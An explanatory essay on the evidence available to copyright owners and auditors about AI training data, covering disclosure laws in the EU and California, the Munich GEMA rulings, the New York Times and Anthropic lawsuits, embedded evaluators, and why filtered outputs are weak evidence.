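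Testing can also make a mark less useful for later tests. To score the strings through a commercial interface, the owner has to send them to the developer, who may keep them and train later models on them. If the owner sends every string equally often, that training shouldn't cause false positives, but it could make the published string harder to distinguish from the others. A court case might also make the mark public, and new models could then learn it from news reports.

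Planted marks do not help with work that is already online. An author can mark a new edition, but a positive result would show only that the developer had collected text from that edition. Unmarked copies of the old edition would remain on the web, and a test for the mark would not detect training on them.

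## What external auditors can establish with and without access to the data

An author whose book has been online for years can't plant a mark in it, and she learns very little if she fails to extract its text from a model. She can also read what the developer has disclosed, ask the developer about the book, or sue. Evidence from outputs helps with each of these, since it can show that a developer's statement is false or give her grounds for a lawsuit, but it rarely establishes what the developer did.

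### The EU's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began.

Developers have to fill in a six-page template with sections on public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls it a "common minimal baseline". For scraped data, developers list the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content, and smaller companies can list fewer. A national newspaper may well find its site there, but a poet with a forty-page website almost certainly won't, even if the developer scraped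 it.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for public summaries of training content and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five. The Phi-4 document scored 33 percent for transparency. It had a sentence about Microsoft following the laws on personal information where it should have stated whether Microsoft used public data.

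The summary for Bielik, a Polish model from the open project SpeakLeash, is a better test of what the template can do, because it is a serious attempt and scored 88 percent. It describes data from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and mentions Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. Someone who writes for the Kashubian Wikipedia can therefore conclude, without testing the model, that the data included pages from that site and that SpeakLeash chose them knowingly. The writer's own article was probably among them.

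A Polish novelist trying to find out whether Bielik was trained on her novel learns much less from SpeakLeash's summary. For its public datasets, the summary refers readers to separate papers, so she would have to find the datasets there and search them. Even if her novel was in none of them, it could have been in Mistral's data, because SpeakLeash made Bielik by training a Mistral model further. SpeakLeash's summary could not rule that out, and Mistral had published no summary.

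The summary for Apertus, the openly documented Swiss model, got the highest grades. It is useful mainly because its developers used public datasets that anyone can search. But a developer can also get a high grade because it had little to disclose. Bria AI, which makes an image generator, scored 87 percent for transparency with a summary that describes only licensed data, about which the template requires few details.

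Blankvoort and colleagues graded the documents without comparing them with the training data. Leaked artifacts allow a partial check of what a developer discloses. Suppose a developer states that it trained only on licensed pictures, but its model generates pictures of invented football matches with the watermark of an agency it has no licence from. The statement is then very probably wrong. A thousand pictures without such a watermark would be only weak evidence that the statement is true.

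### What California requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, according to the CADE Project's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*. Developers must post information about their training data in 12 categories, including whether the data contains copyrighted works. The law requires only "high-level" information and does not define the term, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out.

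The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted their training data statements by the deadline, while xAI sued to have the California law struck down. Another firm, Goodwin (2026), describes OpenAI's statement as a short summary and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that neither statement gives details of individual datasets.

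A developer's acknowledgement that it used copyrighted text barely helps an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on one particular book. Almost any developer of a large language model would have to acknowledge this, so the likelihood ratio for any one title is about 1. The dates when the developer collected its data, which the law also covers, could be more useful, because investigators need texts that the model can't have seen, and a collection date is a better guide to these than an advertised knowledge cutoff.

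### The dispute over AB 412

AB 412, a California bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have let copyright owners ask a developer whether its training data included particular works. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the version of June 11, 2026. An owner would send proof of identity and the works' US Copyright Office registration numbers. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data and list the works it found. The search would have to catch excerpts, cropped pictures and other near-copies, not only exact matches. An owner who got no answer could sue for $1,000 per violation, and each further day of delay would count as a new violation.

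The sponsors were the Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Supporters mainly argued that under AB 2013, artists can find out whether a specific work was used for training only by suing, and that few can afford to sue some of the world's richest companies.

US copyright law makes it particularly hard for unknown artists to prove copying. To win a case over an AI picture that resembles her drawing, an artist still needs direct evidence of copying or evidence that the developer had access to the drawing, for instance because it was widely distributed. An artist whose drawing was on one small website may have no such evidence until a court orders the developer to provide it.

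The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that nobody has a usable list of copyrighted works to compare with the training data. EFF (2026) wrote that the Copyright Office's records do not allow mass automated searches. Photographers and newspapers can register many items as a group, with little information about each one, and an owner may register a work after the developer has already searched. Registration may also vary from one picture to the next on the photo site Flickr.

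This is a strong objection to making developers list every copyrighted work in advance, which is how EFF read the May 28 version. It is weaker against the June 11 version, in which owners supply the registration numbers. But the bill did not require owners to also send a copy of the work good enough to train on. A developer could look up a novel by its title, but could hardly find an untitled photograph from a group registration. The bill did allow developers to request other information they reasonably needed, and a thumbnail or a short code computed from the picture might have solved most of the problem.

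EFF also argued that uncertainty about training data had not stopped owners from suing, since they had brought more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. That shows that some owners can sue, but an illustrator with one registered drawing is in a different position from a newspaper. A coalition of the bill's other opponents complained that it would create "a state-compelled prelitigation discovery regime". Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, and the bill's supporters wanted owners to have roughly that kind of access before suing.

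The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. On August 13, 2026, a committee held it under submission, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026). This effectively ended its chances in the 2025–2026 session.

### What the Munich court took lyrics to prove

GEMA, a German collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, using custom chatbots with web search turned off. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (November 11, 2025), the Munich court LG München I found the lyrics clearly recognizable in the answers, although ChatGPT had altered them.

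OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show that a user can make a model produce almost anything, it submitted a prompt made of 13 small riddles. One asked for another word for "without breath", and another for six times six. The answers, joined together, included lines from two of the songs, "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court thought the example supported GEMA, because OpenAI's riddles had supplied the lines almost word by word, whereas GEMA's questions contained little more than a title. The court also ruled out a chance match, because the lyrics were too long and complex.

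OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, so the court did not need the outputs to establish that. The court treated the outputs as proof that the models had memorized the lyrics. Unlike the London court in the Getty case, it held that the model therefore contained copies.

The lawsuit also produced information about where the lyrics came from. German law lets developers copy web pages for automated analysis unless the owner objects, so OpenAI had a reason to describe its sources. It told the court that all the lyrics had come from websites that did not block CCBot, the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl. GEMA could not have learned this from any number of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still open in July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

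The Suno judgment, LG München I (2026), shows why such admissions matter. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, title and style of each song, and repeated the same prompt up to 176 times. By GEMA's account, it then chose the output that showed the infringement most strikingly, though it maintained that the others infringed too. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts produce 352. If a melody resembled the original by chance once in 1,000 recordings, there would be about a 30 percent chance of finding at least one such match among 352. But the judgment lists the songs' presence in the training data among the facts of the case, so the court did not have to infer it from the selected recordings. The ruling is not final.

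### The newspapers and OpenAI's logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and other newspapers brought similar claims. The newspapers submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to have the claims dismissed, but Judge Sidney Stein let the main ones continue. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), Stein held that the examples, together with widely publicized cases, supported "a plausible inference of copyright infringement by third parties", meaning ChatGPT's users.

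Stein took the outputs to show only that the newspapers' claim was plausible, a much lower standard than proof. Discovery had begun before this April 2025 ruling, and in autumn 2024 the newspapers' experts were already inspecting OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided.

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organizations each asked Judge Stein to rule without a trial. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one per 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. OpenAI's figure is relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces the newspapers for readers, and the publishers' figure to what OpenAI copied. Both could be right, because a model can train on millions of articles and recite almost none of them in ordinary use. Nobody could therefore have estimated the number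 of articles taken from the number of reproductions in the logs.

The evidence in the logs also depends on when OpenAI recorded them. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reciting protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An outsider who tests ChatGPT today sees only outputs that pass the current filters.

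Discovery is slow, and the parties may learn things too late to use them. In August 2026 Stein refused to let the newspapers allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models, because they had not justified changing their claims at that stage (Whitford, 2026, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*). The public also sees only part of the evidence. For example, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is available only in a redacted version. Other authors whose work may be in the same dataset may learn nothing from an inspection, even if it settles the facts for the judge and the parties.

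### A case that turned on the source

The writers who sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic* established more without relying on outputs. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the court found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022, then switched in 2024 to buying millions of printed books, cutting them up and scanning them. The judge ruled that training on books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled and set up a $1.5 billion fund.

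The ruling depended on where each copy came from, which is especially hard to determine from outputs. Researchers who got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel could conclude that Anthropic had trained on its text. They could not tell from the output whether the copy was a pirated ebook or a scanned paperback, because either could have produced the same result.

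A download log can show that a company had a book, but not that the company trained on it. Anthropic did not train Claude on every book it had, and kept some copies only for possible later use. To prove that a company acquired a book and then trained on it, an author would need the download log, the list of files in the training set, and ideally a message showing who approved this. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, for example, the evidence showed that Meta turned to pirate libraries with Mark Zuckerberg's approval, after finding it harder than expected to license books.

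### Evaluators inside the companies

Some independent evaluators now have far more access than the public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

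This "employee-like" access does not automatically include the training data, because a company can restrict its datasets even among its own staff. At OpenAI, whether it does depends on the scope agreed with each assessor. An evaluator would have good reason to ask for the data. If a model trained on the questions in a safety test, or on discussions of them, its good behaviour in that test may be misleading, and searching the data is the most direct way to check whether it did.

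Copyright owners would gain less, because an evaluator who found a novelist's book in the data might be unable to tell her about it when the company considers the contents confidential. An agreed search service would help owners more. The evaluator would check a work against the data and report only whether it found a match. Neither company has announced such a service.

### Why clean outputs are becoming weaker evidence

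Artifacts will probably become rarer even if developers keep collecting the same material. Removing duplicates reduces memorization, although the model still learns from the copy that remains. Data filters can remove the most recognizable traces, as Stability's did with watermarked pictures, and output filters can block recited training data before it reaches the user.

OpenAI told the Munich court that it takes many measures to prevent its models from generating training text. It also argued that no current method can make a trained model unlearn a particular text. If so, these measures may keep a song out of the answers while the model still has it memorized. GEMA similarly said that Suno's safeguards addressed the outputs and not the memorization.

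Output filters make a failed search for artifacts weaker evidence that a developer did not use an archive. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the developer used it. Without filters, a search succeeds on 40 percent of the models that trained on the archive and almost never on other models, so a failed search lowers the probability from 20 to about 13 percent. If new filters reduce the success rate to 2 percent, a failed search lowers it only to 19.7 percent. An auditor who treats the two failures alike will mistake filtered outputs for cleaner training data. A successful search becomes rare but remains strong evidence, provided false matches are still much rarer than real ones.

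Synthetic data also weakens the evidence. If a developer trains a model only on rewritten articles, the outputs give little indication of whether the developer collected the originals or used text that someone else's model had already rewritten.

If a model recites a news article, that is good evidence that the developer trained on the text, but it is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it was when few licences for training data existed. Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing that AI companies are often buying the rights to the works they use, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The recited article may therefore come from an archive that the developer paid for.

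If American courts look only at how easy a book is to extract, as Lemley and Cooper expect, a developer could reduce its liability by making extraction harder. This would also deprive outsiders of evidence about the training data. Harder extraction would prevent some harm, because readers could no longer get the book for free from the model. But an author who cares about the original copying of the book for training would have to rely more on disclosure and discovery.

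### Reasons for secrecy and for access

Developers' main public reason for secrecy is competition. GEMA complained in Munich that OpenAI treated information about its training data as a trade secret, and the court issued two confidentiality orders. Competition is a fairly strong reason to withhold the proportions of different sources and the filtering methods, which competitors could imitate, but a much weaker reason to withhold whether a dataset contains a particular novel. But a publisher that could ask about 100,000 titles would learn a good deal about how a developer selects books, so an enquiry system needs some limit on what copyright owners can do with the answers.

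Legal exposure is probably at least as important. A developer that tells an author it used her book helps her prove part of a case against it. This explains why few developers volunteer the information, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, because disclosure is dangerous only if the use may have been unlawful. Opponents of AB 412 raised a separate and reasonable objection that penalties of $1,000 per violation, renewed daily, could heavily punish an honest mistake in matching a work.

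Privacy is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million private ChatGPT conversations and said it had complied with the court's order. Those conversations record what users asked, and most have nothing to do with newspapers. Searching the training set for a newspaper's own articles would expose far less about users. Publishing the whole training set would be worse for privacy than either, because web pages contain personal details that anyone could then search for.

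Auditors can answer most of their questions without a public copy of the data. To check whether a benchmark leaked or a novel was included, they need someone independent to run a search that tolerates small changes in wording, and a record of where each matching file came from. The developer could still keep its data mix and filters secret. Auditors would also need to know which datasets the search covered. A search of the final training set can miss text that the developer paraphrased before training, and a search of one model's data can miss what an earlier model passed on to it.
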